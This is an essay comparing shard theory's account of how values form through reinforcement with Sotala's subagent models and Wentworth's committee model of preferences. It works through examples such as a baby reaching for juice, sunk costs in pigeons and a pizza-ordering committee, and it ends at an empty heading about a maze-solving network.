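# Shard theory and subagent models of mind compared

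## How shard theory says values form

Shard theory is an account of how people form their values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set it out in the September 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*. Both worked on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and they hoped that understanding human values better would help with that work. Other writers in the same circle also divide the mind into parts. Kaj Sotala describes the mind as a collection of subagents, and John Wentworth models an agent as a committee whose members must all accept a change before it happens.

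Shard theory and subagent models are all meant to explain why one person pursues conflicting goals. A man resolves to stop drinking, avoids the bar for a week, goes in when he walks past it on Friday, and resolves to stop again on Saturday. Decision theorists usually describe an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a fixed score, and the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher score. No single score for drinking fits this man's week. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sotala and his host discussed how a person's goal can change when they enter a situation and change back when they leave it. A utility function can account for this if each outcome includes the situation, so that a beer at the bar and the same beer at home get separate scores, but it then needs a new entry for every situation and predicts very little about the next one.

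Pope and Turner take their vocabulary from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and sometimes receives a signal called a reward. A learning rule then makes whatever produced the action more likely to run again. A world model is what a system has learned about how the world works, including the results of actions. A planner is the process that proposes courses of action and uses the world model to predict their results.

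Shard theory is based on three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes influence its layout and learning rules, but its fine connections hold no inborn knowledge of dogs, money or death. Second, the brain builds its world model without a teacher, by predicting what it is about to perceive and correcting itself when the prediction fails. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of vision before looking straight at it. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by simple circuits that the genome hard-wires below the cortex, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue.

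Pope and Turner defend the claim that the cortex starts out random by arguing that the genome cannot directly access learned concepts. A child's concept of death forms somewhere in the cortex, probably at no predictable place, so the genome cannot contain wiring that finds the concept and attaches fear to it. The genome can hardwire responses only to crude signals such as sweetness or pain, and more elaborate values have to develop from those.

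### The baby and the juice pouch

Shard theory's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. The baby waves its arms about, knocks a juice pouch and gets some juice on its tongue, which makes the sugar circuit fire. Credit assignment, the step in which a learning system determines which of its recent computations to strengthen, then follows. The brain's version is probably crude. Udell suggests it may strengthen whatever ran in the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. Much of what it strengthens is random twitching, which brings no juice next time and fades. But it also strengthens a useful rule, roughly "if a juice pouch is in the middle of my view, reach for it", and after a few more sips the baby has a dependable reflex.

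Meanwhile, the baby has been learning through prediction that things still exist when it cannot see them. One day the pouch is behind it. The baby turns round, reaches and drinks, and credit assignment strengthens the turning along with the reaching. Since the pouch was out of view, the world model's representation of a pouch behind the baby must have triggered the turn. From then on, the baby's juice-seeking depends on a concept, and anything that activates the concept can start it.

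Planning develops later and is poor at first. The planner generates a few actions, the world model predicts where each leads, and the circuits that respond to juice also respond to predicted juice. If the world model predicts that crawling to the kitchen will lead to juice, those circuits make the baby more likely to crawl there. When the trip succeeds, the reward strengthens the whole chain of computations that led to it.

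Pope and Turner call the resulting cluster a shard, meaning a set of learned, contextually activated computations that influence decisions and grew out of similar past rewards. A single if-then reflex inside it is a subshard. "Context" means the mental inputs that reach a circuit at a given moment, so a memory of juice can activate the juice shard just as a pouch on the table can. They use "value" for any contextual influence on decision-making, from caring for a friend to wanting a donut. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, Turner's research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The reward circuits fire, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

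An older child has many shards, and they often favour different plans, as when the juice is in the kitchen and the child's mother is in the garden. Each active shard pushes for or against the available plans in whatever way has worked before. Pope and Turner call this push a bid, though they add that shards are not full subagents. The process roughly resembles how the lamprey, a jawless fish, chooses what to do, as Stephan Guyenet describes it in *The Hungry Brain*. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. Structures called the basal ganglia block every behaviour by default and release the one with the strongest signal. The lamprey only has to select one behaviour, however, while the child needs a single workable plan that takes account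 of several shards at once. Pope and Turner give no formula for how bids combine, so the theory cannot be used to predict which of two strong shards will prevail.

Pope and Turner think a creature that learns from reward need not end up wanting reward, because credit assignment strengthens only the computations that took part in a decision. When the baby crawled to the kitchen, those computations were about juice. None had the form "if this will activate my sugar circuit, do it", because the baby has no concept of its sugar circuit. Credit assignment therefore strengthens the computations about juice and has no computation about reward to strengthen. By the time the child can understand what reward is, other values already guide its decisions. Udell applies the point to heroin. People know that it would activate their reward circuits very strongly, but most never take it, because they foresee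 that a drug shard would crowd out everything else they care about.

That argument depends heavily on foresight. In *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), a review of the theory against research on learning, Rishika Bose describes experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own reward pathways through electrodes. They pressed it to exhaustion and ignored food even when starving. Shard theory is consistent with this behavior, since pressing the lever is what came before each reward. But the rats had no warning of what the lever would do to them, and reinforcement alone did not protect their other motives.

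### Sweets, children and pigeons

The same mechanism explains some adult behaviour. A shopper who is trying to eat well avoids the supermarket's sweets aisle. On shard theory, her health shard is active while she stands among the vegetables, and her sweets shard is quiet, though the sight of chocolate would activate it. Her world model predicts what she would do in front of the chocolate, so the health shard bids for a longer route that avoids the aisle. If she simply preferred health to sweets, she could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. Lawrence Chan uses nearly the same example in a critical summary of the theory from December 2022 to illustrate the further claim that shards capable of planning gain control over the others.

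Udell adds the example of a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear that it would feed an egotistical streak. A fixed utility function can explain this choice, though Udell thinks it makes the choice mysterious. As Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, an agent with foresight that wants something will normally also want to go on wanting it. Such an agent would also avoid the law school if it expected the place to change its goals. But a fixed utility function doesn't explain how experience could change an agent's goals, and shard theory offers an explanation.

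Pope and Turner also use shard theory to explain why people are more willing to help those nearby. Many people would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but would not give the price of the suit to save a child in another country. The philosopher Peter Singer made this comparison famous to argue that distance should not matter. Pope and Turner argue that when a person found helping rewarding, the other person was usually close by, crying and then calming down, or smiling. The shard that grew from those occasions therefore responds strongly to a child in the water and weakly to a charity's letter. The explanation is neat, but an evolutionary psychologist could attribute the same behaviour to an instinct suited to life in small groups, so the case does little to favour shard theory over its rivals.

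The sunk-cost effect is harder for shard theory to explain. People persist with a project because of what they have already put into it, even when stopping would leave them better off. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that adults make this mistake by overextending a cultural rule against waste, and that children and animals, who lack the rule, do not make it. A learned mistake like this would fit shard theory well, but in 2005 Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino found a very similar effect in pigeons. Their birds pecked a key for food on trials that usually needed few pecks but sometimes needed many more. A pigeon could always abandon a trial and start a new one, which would probably be short. The birds often kept pecking anyway, especially when no visible signal showed that the trial had become a long one. Pope and Turner admit that the sunk-cost effect in pigeons does not fit their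 account. Since pigeons have no culture, the bias looks more like something built in than something a person learns growing up.

More recent neuroscience may resolve this problem. Stanford's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect* (2026) describes a mechanism in which the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the brain's reward system, links effort to the value placed on rewards. If the reward signal grows with effort, and does so in birds too, then ordinary reinforcement would favour persistence and shard theory could accommodate the pigeons' behaviour. But a hard-wired circuit, rather than the history of learning, would then explain the bias.

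### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, brought a much broader version of that worry in October 2022. He argued that shard theory revives the "blank slate" view of human nature and that behaviour genetics has already refuted it. His evidence concerns heritability, the ratio of genetic variance to total variance in a trait within a population:

*h*² = *V*(genetic) / *V*(total)

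A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 49%. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and cites studies that find some heritability in food preferences, religiosity and moral intuitions, while the family in which children grow up seems to explain rather little. He adds that heritability often rises with age, as it does for intelligence, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thinks a theory of learned values should predict a fall instead. Brain imaging has also found genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, whereas Pope and Turner assume that this wiring starts out random.

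Fuentes and Bird (2022) stress that heritability figures like these are correlational, and that they measure neither the relative contribution of nature and nurture nor the variance that genes cause. Twin studies also tend to compare people within one culture, so they cannot detect a value that everyone in the culture learns.

Pope replied that he had expected numbers of about this size. His rough guess was that genes account for half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He argued that reward circuits differ between people and act throughout life, so small genetic differences have decades to shape what someone learns to care about. Artificial agents show the same pattern, acting at random before training and coming to reflect their reward function only as training proceeds. Genes can also influence how neurons connect locally without encoding particular knowledge in the connections.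 Mathematical skill, for example, is heritable, but few people think the genome contains a circuit for algebra.

This deals with Miller's point about age and most of his twin data, but it does less to answer the argument about access. Miller objected that the genome doesn't need to "scan" a finished brain, just as it doesn't need to scan a finished spine to build one. Pope answered that he was making the narrower claim that a hard-wired circuit has difficulty locating a concept the brain will only learn later, a problem that doesn't arise with a spine. He also argued that three billion base pairs are too few to specify most of what an adult brain contains. A reader pointed out that a short program can produce long and highly structured output, and Miller pointed out that the genome can rely on regular features of the environment to complete development. For example, lungs need oxygen to grow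 properly, but that doesn't mean they learn their structure from the air.

The two sides disagree about how much of human motivation has a specific design behind it. Heritability figures can't settle this, since both accounts predict that relatives resemble each other. Pope said that shard theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, the theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, and the observed level is not evidence for it. Turner said he would put less weight on the rest of the account if the cortex turned out not to be mostly learned from scratch.

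### Conscious goals and other people

Bose focuses less on genes than on the kinds of learning that the theory omits. The review was a four-week course project and reports no new experiments, but it compares the theory with much established psychology, some of which is consistent with it. In a 2016 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours then captured their attention, more strongly in people who released more dopamine. Past reward had changed what people noticed, much as Pope and Turner would predict.

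Bose objects that this is conditioning, and that people also learn in other ways. A student can decide to concentrate on a lecture, and neuroscientists associate that "top-down" control with a different brain network from the one that makes a bright or previously rewarding object stand out. A dieter can reach for juice, remember the diet and take water instead. Bose also suggests that people get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from what others tell or show them, not from their own rewards.

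Shard theory can explain part of this. Thoughts are part of the context that activates shards, so a resolution to diet can activate one just as a cake can, and the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is already using a plan to prevent an impulse. Instruction is harder to explain. When a doctor's warning changes what a man eats that same evening, there has been no time for a long run of rewarding meals to form a new value. Pope and Turner could say that an old value, his fear of illness, has become linked to a new belief. That is plausible for him but rather less so for someone who adopts a wholly new ideal from a book. Udell conceded a related gap in 2022. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they get older, sometimes long after the event and without fresh punishment, and it is unclear how reward circuits below the cortex could use their improved understanding.

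Byrnes, writing in December 2025, counts shard theory among the explanations of human motivation that he finds wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. He proposes that people have an innate "Approval Reward", which fires when someone who is paying attention to them seems pleased, and later also when they imagine what their friends and idols would think. He uses this to explain how a person can want candy and also want not to want it. On his account, the urge comes from rewards such as taste, and the desire that the person endorses comes mostly from approval. Someone saving for a car feels proud from the first week, so patience is also rewarded immediately. Like Pope and Turner, Byrnes derives values from reinforcement. But his reward circuit responds to the content of a person's thoughts, which makes it much harder for the genome to specify than a sugar detector, and he says the details of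 how it works are not yet settled.

A contributor to a later forum thread, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, thought the theory described how humans usually work fairly well, but suited animals better than adult human motivation. The contributor offered no new data, and data on people would be hard to get. When a reader asked in 2022 for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, the answer was to test its assumptions about the brain, because a person's present shards should depend sensitively on that person's past rewards. No experimenter has a record of those rewards, so a preference that the theory did not predict could mean either that the theory is wrong or that the experimenter was wrong about the volunteer's childhood.

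## Sotala's subagents and Wentworth's committees

Pope and Turner give no rule for how competing bids turn into one decision. Kaj Sotala had taken up that question three years earlier in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, an essay series he began in January 2019. He divides the brain into subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness and calls many of them subagents. Later in 2019, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the same word in a mathematical argument about preferences. His subagents are scoring rules, each with a veto, and his argument doesn't depend on facts about the brain.

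### How bids compete

Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) takes its selection process from work on the basal ganglia by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others. As in the lamprey, bids compete in the basal ganglia. A leading bid weakens its rivals through connections that loop back to the systems that sent them, until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. Sotala imagines someone eating in Jurassic Park. While she eats, her hunger system's bids suppress her threat system. When two velociraptors come in through the window, the threat system's bid becomes much stronger, the loop begins to suppress hunger instead, and she runs.

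Bids also carry different weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts according to past outcomes. For example, someone might check social media whenever he is bored. He sometimes finds something interesting, which strengthens the habit, although he thinks he was better off when his mind wandered. He decides that when he is bored he will smile, attend to pleasant sensations and let his thoughts drift. At first the old habit wins before he remembers the plan, which is why some programmes for changing behaviour spend weeks only on noticing the urge. Once he notices it, a goal-directed subagent can bid for the new habit. If the new habit is more pleasant, a new circuit that responds to boredom gains weight, and eventually it wins without the goal-directed subagent's help.

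This example uses "subagent" for two very different things. The goal-directed subagent compares the predicted results of actions, while the habitual one links a cue to a response without working out where the response will lead. Sotala relies on a 2010 review by Redgrave and colleagues of what puts each kind in control. Long practice favours habit, as does chronic stress, which makes rats insensitive to changes in a reward's value. An animal stays goal-directed if it gets a pellet after every fixed number of responses. Giving the pellet for the first response after some interval encourages habit, because the link between acting and eating is looser. An experienced driver steers and changes gear out of habit while talking, but goal-directed control returns, after a delay, when a pedestrian steps into the road. In a computational model by Daw and colleagues, whichever system currently makes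 the more accurate predictions takes control. Sotala suggests that the brain may similarly track which subsystems predict best and give their bids extra weight. The experiments support two modes of control, but they don't show that either mode consists of subagents.

A subsystem's influence depends on the stakes as well as on its past success. Sotala thinks the competition between subsystems approximates an expected utility calculation, in which each subsystem's confidence counts for more when its concern is important. He gives no equation, but as an illustration, suppose a planning subagent is 80% confident that speaking up in a meeting will help, and its concern has a weight of 1. Another subagent sees a 10% chance of humiliation, and its concern has a weight of 20. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.8 for speaking and 2 against, so the person stays silent.

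Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, calls the second sort of subagent a protector. Protectors block whatever resembles a past catastrophe, and a person can accumulate several. Sotala's invented example, Eric, learned as a child that refusing people was unsafe, so as an adult one protector makes him say yes to everything, which leaves him no time. He still can't refuse, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that fails too, a third brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. Each new protector makes some sense as a fix for the one before, but nobody would have planned the overall result.

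Sotala uses such cases to explain when people act coherently, by which he means roughly that they switch to a better strategy for achieving their goals once they become aware of it. Someone who does the chores in a wasteful order, for example, will usually change the order when a friend points it out. Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, looks like a failure of coherence. Sotala describes it as disagreement among subagents. Some are convinced that the new behaviour is better, others are not, and the system's overall judgement favours the old one.

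But an observer can learn the overall judgement only from what the person does. If the person picks up the phone, the bids must have favoured the phone, so almost any behaviour can count as coherent after the fact. Sotala's account is more useful where it predicts which habits will be hard to change. He expects difficulty when the old behaviour brings immediate, familiar rewards and the benefits of the new one are remote or known only from reading about them. He also expects it when the old behaviour occasionally brings a large reward, as when the phone turns up a really good article. Where the new habit is unambiguously better, he expects quick change. A psychologist could test these predictions without measuring bids, but Sotala supports them mostly with his own experience.

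### A rule that looks like a motive

In Sotala's *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (2019), thoughts compete as well as actions. The essay builds on a model by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in which the brain contains if-then rules that change what is in consciousness. When someone multiplies 12 by 13, for example, one step turns 10 × 12 into 120, another turns 3 × 12 into 36, and a third adds them to make 156. The current contents of consciousness count as evidence for some rules over others. The first rule to accumulate enough evidence fires, and the process repeats with the new contents. Credit assignment then strengthens successful rules, as in shard theory.

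The idea of a threshold comes from experiments in which people judge which way dots are moving on a screen. People answer faster when the movement is clearer, and they become slower and more cautious when told that they are doing worse than others. A model with four parameters fits such results well. Extending it to choosing a snack requires also assuming that memories serve as the evidence, and extending it to choosing what to think about is even more speculative.

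If a person's anger often gets them into trouble, their brain may gradually learn a rule that changes the contents of consciousness before the angry reaction can start. The rule grows stronger as trouble becomes rarer. A therapist might describe a part of this person that wants to keep the anger hidden, but in Sotala's model that part need only be a rule reinforced by past results. He borrows an example from a blogger called Hazard, who was upset on a camping trip because someone had forgotten half the food. Hazard decided to stop feeling upset, succeeded, and felt proud of his self-control. Sotala's interpretation is that the pride rewarded Hazard for blocking the feeling. Such blocking can become so automatic that a person no longer notices having any feelings to block.

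Sotala also uses the threshold to explain inner conflict. For example, a woman may wonder whether to trust a friend in a risky venture. If all her reasons for trusting him come to mind first, they may settle the matter before she thinks of any reason against, and the reverse could happen too. So each set of reasons keeps interrupting the other, and she feels torn and decides nothing. Some therapeutic methods ask people to hear both sides out before deciding. If Sotala is right, this works because hearing one side out no longer risks settling the matter before the other is heard.

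Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, treats the agency of both a whole person and their parts as a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works for many purposes but fails when the details it leaves out matter. A critic on LessWrong, where Sotala and Wentworth both published, accepted "part" as a metaphor in casual conversation but called it bad reductionism because the word leads people to read human intentions into learned behaviour. This objection doesn't refute Sotala's mechanism, since the anger example works with rules alone, but the word "subagent" adds little to the explanation in that example.

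### Wentworth's pizza committee

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) begins with the standard argument for describing agents by utility functions. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will be back to the original item with three fewer pennies. Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they contain no such cycle. This is narrower than Sotala's coherence, which concerns how people respond when they learn of a better strategy. Consistent preferences don't always amount to a utility function, because they can be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

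Wentworth's example is a committee that orders pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. With the pepperoni member's score listed first, plain cheese scores (0,0), pepperoni (1,0), mushroom (0,1), and a pizza with both toppings (1,1). The committee approves a change only if it lowers neither member's score.

| Proposed change | Effect on the two scores | Result |
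|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese to pepperoni | +1, 0 | Passes |
| Pepperoni to both | 0, +1 | Passes |
| Pepperoni to mushroom | −1, +1 | Pepperoni member blocks |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | +1, −1 | Mushroom member blocks |
| Both to mushroom | −1, 0 | Pepperoni member blocks |

Five of the twelve possible changes pass. The committee keeps whichever of pepperoni or mushroom it already has, but it isn't indifferent between them. Suppose each member values a dollar at a tenth of a topping, and someone offers to replace the mushroom pizza with a pepperoni pizza and a dollar for each member. The offer scores (1.1, 0.1), so the mushroom member would lose 0.9 and refuse. An indifferent agent would accept.

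No single score per pizza can reproduce these choices. If pepperoni scored higher, the committee would trade mushroom for it, and if the scores were equal, it would swap either one for the other if offered a dollar. Yet no series of trades can leave the committee with its original pizza and less money, because it accepts only trades that leave every member at least as well off.

Wentworth also points out the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences. One way to show this is to rank the options from worst to best without contradicting any of the agent's preferences. The pizzas allow two such rankings: plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both; and plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both. Wentworth calls the scores from one ranking a "weak" utility function. It agrees with every real preference but adds one between pepperoni and mushroom that the agent lacks. If the committee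 has one member for each ranking, these added preferences cancel out, because one member blocks swapping pepperoni for mushroom and the other blocks the reverse. The same method works for any finite set of options.

Giving every possible line a seat usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that will do is the order dimension of the preferences. More exactly, it is the smallest *n* for which every option can have *n* scores, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, such that

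the agent prefers B to A exactly when *u*ᵢ(B) ≥ *u*ᵢ(A) for every *i*, and *u*ᵢ(B) > *u*ᵢ(A) for at least one *i*.

The pizza example has order dimension 2. With infinitely many options the order dimension can be infinite, and even a finite one could be implausibly large. One reader pointed out that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so unless the order dimension grows very slowly, a committee could need more members than there are atoms. Another reader thought human preferences probably have enough structure to avoid this, since people care about a limited number of things and not about arbitrary differences between states of the world.

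The committee's rule also leaves some choices open. The committee prefers both pepperoni and mushroom to plain cheese, so if it has plain cheese, it accepts whichever is offered first and then refuses to trade it for the other. If someone offers both at once, the members' scores do not determine which it takes. Wentworth has since argued, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that such committees tend to make agreements that fill the gaps in their preferences.

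### Preferences that depend on the route

Which pizza the committee ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Wentworth thinks this kind of path dependence is the main reason to take incomplete preferences seriously. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences contradict each other if each city is a single state, but not if New York counts as two states, one for each route. The two states look the same from outside but differ in what Wentworth calls hidden state, the internal variables that affect later choices. No trip leads directly from one to the other, so the traveller can't choose between them, and the ranking must leave that pair out. A committee can then represent the choices as before.

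In a market, the hidden state is who owns what. Suppose a tea drinker and a coffee drinker each have $50 and spend it all on their own drink at a dollar a cup, so that together they buy 50 cups of each. If the coffee drinker first wins $20 from the other in a bet on the weather, they buy 30 cups of tea and 70 of coffee at the same prices. If the weather had gone the other way, the numbers would be reversed. The pair will not agree to undo the transfer, because the winner would be worse off. Wentworth concludes that a market has no utility function in general, although markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit. He presents this as something economists already know. A commenter who later searched the economics literature with a colleague found a proof only for utility functions of a restricted form. The commenter said the general claim was fairly easy to show informally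 but had never been properly written up.

### Representing choices and describing a brain

The theorem shows that some committee would make the same choices as the agent, but it leaves open whether the agent contains one. Different committees can also make the same choices. For example, two members might both like both toppings but disagree about which is better, so that plain cheese scores (0,0), pepperoni (2,1), mushroom (1,2) and both (3,3). They would accept the same five changes as the earlier pair, and so would a single cook who followed the rule "never take a topping off".

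Wentworth goes beyond the theorem in conjecturing that people behave approximately like committees of utility maximisers. He reasons that evolution, like competition between firms, tends to eliminate waste, but there is no particular reason for it to eliminate path dependence, and human behaviour looks highly path-dependent. He also expects that if an AI could one day work out a person's preferences from a complete map of their brain's connections, it would find something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one, though he doubts that either picture is complete.

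A reader objected that incomplete preferences without cycles were a much weaker claim than subagent theories of mind had seemed to make. A commenter replied that ruling out cycles is already a serious restriction, and that evolution favours real committees. If a mutation changes one member of a committee, the result is still a committee and still wastes nothing, whereas a random change to some other design would probably introduce cycles. The commenter offered this as a conjecture, without evidence from actual brains. Sotala's examples don't supply that evidence, because a circuit that turns boredom into reaching for the phone is not an optimiser with a fixed ranking of outcomes. A brain full of such circuits would fit Sotala's account, but Wentworth's bet would be wrong.

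The 2019 argument also leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of members who reason about probabilities could represent uncertain agents too, and called the problem wide open. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already solved part of it, for gambles with known odds. They proved that a set of utility functions with vetoes can represent an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy the usual axioms, except the one requiring that every pair of gambles be ranked. Their result doesn't cover agents whose preferences depend on their history.

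Commenters on *Why Subagents?* also discussed whether real minds need unanimity. One asked whether a majority or plurality of subagents might decide, for instance, what enters consciousness. Unanimity seemed to this commenter to suit a unified mind, whereas people with a lot of akrasia seem to have groups of subagents fighting for control. Another replied that literal unanimity isn't necessary, since certain subagents are strong enough to block a decision in some situations. If one ignores those that are too weak or don't care, the rest look like a committee with vetoes, though the commenter admitted that this was "a little handwavy and metaphorical".

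The answer works as long as the same subagents stay strong, but a further comment described a case in which they don't. Suppose each member of the pizza committee loses influence once it has its favourite topping. When the pizza has pepperoni, the pepperoni member is too weak to stop a change to mushroom. The mushroom member then weakens in turn, and the pizza changes back. If the stronger member will pay a penny for each swap, the committee loses money on every round, which a committee with permanent vetoes would never do. Hidden state doesn't help, because after two swaps the toppings and the members' strengths are the same as at the start. Sotala's bids can vary in this way, since hunger, stress and the sight of a phone all change them. His model therefore allows cycles that Wentworth's committee rules out, possibly including that of the man who goes into the bar every Friday and gives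 up drinking every Saturday.

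## Are shards subagents?

In an appendix to their essay, Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents. Some shards are as simple as a reflex triggered by the sight of a juice pouch, and others use the world model to assess a plan, but none has a world model or mental workspace of its own. A reader asked whether this applied even to a complicated, long-horizon shard, such as one for earning money in the stock market. Turner guessed that it did, and that even the most advanced shard would have no private world model to query in relative isolation from the rest. He had mainly wanted to stop readers from imagining homunculi, or little people inside the head. He admitted that he knew rather little about how advanced shards behave.

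Private world models would affect behaviour. Suppose a child who wants juice finds the kitchen door locked, and later wants its mother, who is in the kitchen. If all the child's shards share one world model, the child will still know the door is locked. If the juice shard has its own model, the child may try the door again. People mostly behave as if they had one model, but a commenter pointed to signs of partial separation. Bad memories come more easily to someone who is upset, and therapies such as Internal Family Systems seem to reach parts with their own picture of the world. The commenter also cited the idea, which Sotala uses too, that separate memory networks take turns supplying evidence for a decision. The memory that licking juice tasted sweet would then be both a small world model and a shard, or part of one. A different memory would cover when to say "thank you".

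Drawing on different memories is much less than having what Turner meant by a world model. The baby can't work out from the memory of a sweet taste that the pouch is still behind it, or that crawling leads to the kitchen. Turner could accept that shards draw on different memories and still deny that any of them has a whole model. But if moods and motives make some knowledge easier to recall, then the separation between shards' knowledge is a matter of degree, and so is the difference between a shard and a subagent.

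### Chan's contrasts and Sotala's reply

In his critical summary of December 2022, Lawrence Chan compares shard theory with models in which each subagent maximises a utility function. Shards need not be even roughly rational. A baby's juice shard might activate only when the baby sees one particular kind of bottle. Shards are also all learned, whereas subagent models often allow for desires that evolution built in. And by default a shard does no planning or search. Reinforcement will teach the juice shard to bring up memories of juice at useful moments if those memories have often led the planner to choose plans with juice in them. But if the shard has never drawn the planner's attention to a juice pouch, it is no more likely to do that than anything else.

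Sotala replied that much of this described his own model. He said that most of a person's subagents are probably inactive most of the time, and that his 2019 essays had already described learned bids, habits and rules that can look like planning. Chan conceded the point, explaining that he had based his picture of subagents on formal models from AI safety and on Wentworth's essay, and would have classed Sotala's work as closer to shard theory. He still found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since an agent is supposed to have goals. Sotala said he had moved towards "subsystems" and "parts" later in his series for that reason, and might have renamed the series if he had thought of a better name, though he felt the word "subagent" at least kept readers from picturing a person as one rational agent.

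The clearest remaining difference is over what can be innate. Sotala thinks evolution and culture both help set how much weight a subsystem's bids carry, while Pope and Turner think the genome specifies little beyond reward circuits and learning rules. Even this difference is not sharp. Steven Byrnes, replying to Chan, divided disgust into a bodily reaction, which he considers innate; the concept of disgust, which people learn; and the situations that trigger the reaction, which they also mostly learn. A "disgust part" would therefore be partly innate and partly learned, and the same could be true of the threat system in Sotala's Jurassic Park example.

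| | Shards | Sotala's subagents | Wentworth's committee members |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a part is | Learned computations with similar past rewards behind them | Any subsystem that competes for control, including a habit | A utility function with a veto |
| Can it be dormant? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it plan? | Not by default | Some do | The theorem doesn't require it |
| Can it be innate? | No | At least in part | The theorem leaves this open |

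### Writing context into a committee

Wentworth's model is further from shard theory than Sotala's. The LessWrong contributor DragonGod objected that people are not a fixed committee with fixed utility functions. Their preferences change over time, and each preference is more active in some contexts than in others. DragonGod regarded malleable values as a normal feature of generally intelligent systems, not merely a failure of consistency. Wentworth's model could perhaps be extended to cover such values, but calling its parts agents might then be misleading.

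Wentworth's hidden state suggests how to extend it. Take the man who drinks when he is at the bar and prefers not to when he is at home, and treat the place as part of each option. Two committee members can then represent his preferences:

| State | First member's score | Second member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Beer at home | 1 | 3 |
| Water at home | 2 | 4 |
| Water at the bar | 3 | 1 |
| Beer at the bar | 4 | 2 |

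Both members accept switching from beer to water at home and from water to beer at the bar. Any other change lowers a member's score, so that member blocks it. So context-dependent preferences alone don't rule out treating shards as subagents.

The first member ranks everything at the bar above everything at home, and the second does the opposite. Within each place, both share the man's preferences, so neither member corresponds to a wish to drink or a wish to stay sober. Two members are enough for any number of places, however much his tastes vary, provided he strictly ranks the options within each place and doesn't rank options in different places against each other. One member ranks the places in some order, and the other ranks them in reverse.

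With that flexibility, the committee loses most of its explanatory power, as does a utility function with a separate entry for every situation. The man's scores for home and the bar don't help predict what he will drink at a party. Shard theory predicts that he is more likely to drink if the party resembles occasions when he enjoyed drinking. The prediction is vague, because Pope and Turner give no measure of resemblance, but it could turn out false.

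Adding the date to each state accommodates preferences that change over time. No state then recurs, so there can be no cycles, and some committee will fit any history of choices. Wentworth could fairly answer that his theorem concerns which preferences avoid waste and was not meant to explain where preferences come from. But DragonGod's objection still applies to Wentworth's further conjecture that people actually resemble committees.

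### Old ideas and loose boundaries

A later reviewer on LessWrong thought most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that hardly any of the true ones were new. Many had already appeared in writing on multiagent minds and in research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a system for predicting its own inputs. The reviewer found the new claims, such as the claim that the genome has no access to human values, mostly confused. The reviewer also objected to the new vocabulary, because people who learned about "shards" would struggle to find the older research, and researchers from other fields would struggle to contribute.

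The bidding account of the basal ganglia is the clearest case, since it already appeared in Sotala's essays and in Guyenet's description of the lamprey. The reader who noticed the resemblance to lampreys took it as independent corroboration of shard theory. The resemblance does support the idea that parts of a brain compete through bids. But the lamprey account only explains how the fish selects among its behaviours, and shard theory has most to add on how an animal comes to have those behaviours in the first place.

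Another reader complained that shard theorists used words like "motivations" without defining them, and said that, as far as they could tell, nothing ruled out modelling shards as contextually activated subagents with utility functions. An earlier comment by one of the theory's developers makes that reading rather natural. It describes a hypothetical neural network with three layers, or successive stages of computation. One can call this a single agent with three layers or three agents passing messages, and the training process is the same. If each layer specialises in one task, and rewards for a task change only the layer responsible for it, the layers could acquire quite different values, and the network's behaviour would look like a compromise among them.

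Real networks are much less tidy, so the comment describes a continuous range of possible internal agents, with shards as the dense regions. It even treats moral philosophy as a negotiation in which a person's existing shards accept a new one, such as classical utilitarianism, if it doesn't conflict with them too strongly. This view is much closer to a subagent model than the appendix's is. If boundaries can be drawn in several ways, the useful question is which way gives better predictions.

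Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but he argued that informal ideas could still produce predictions that others could check. He had proposed studying a small neural network partly to make the ideas more exact.

### Inside a maze-solving network

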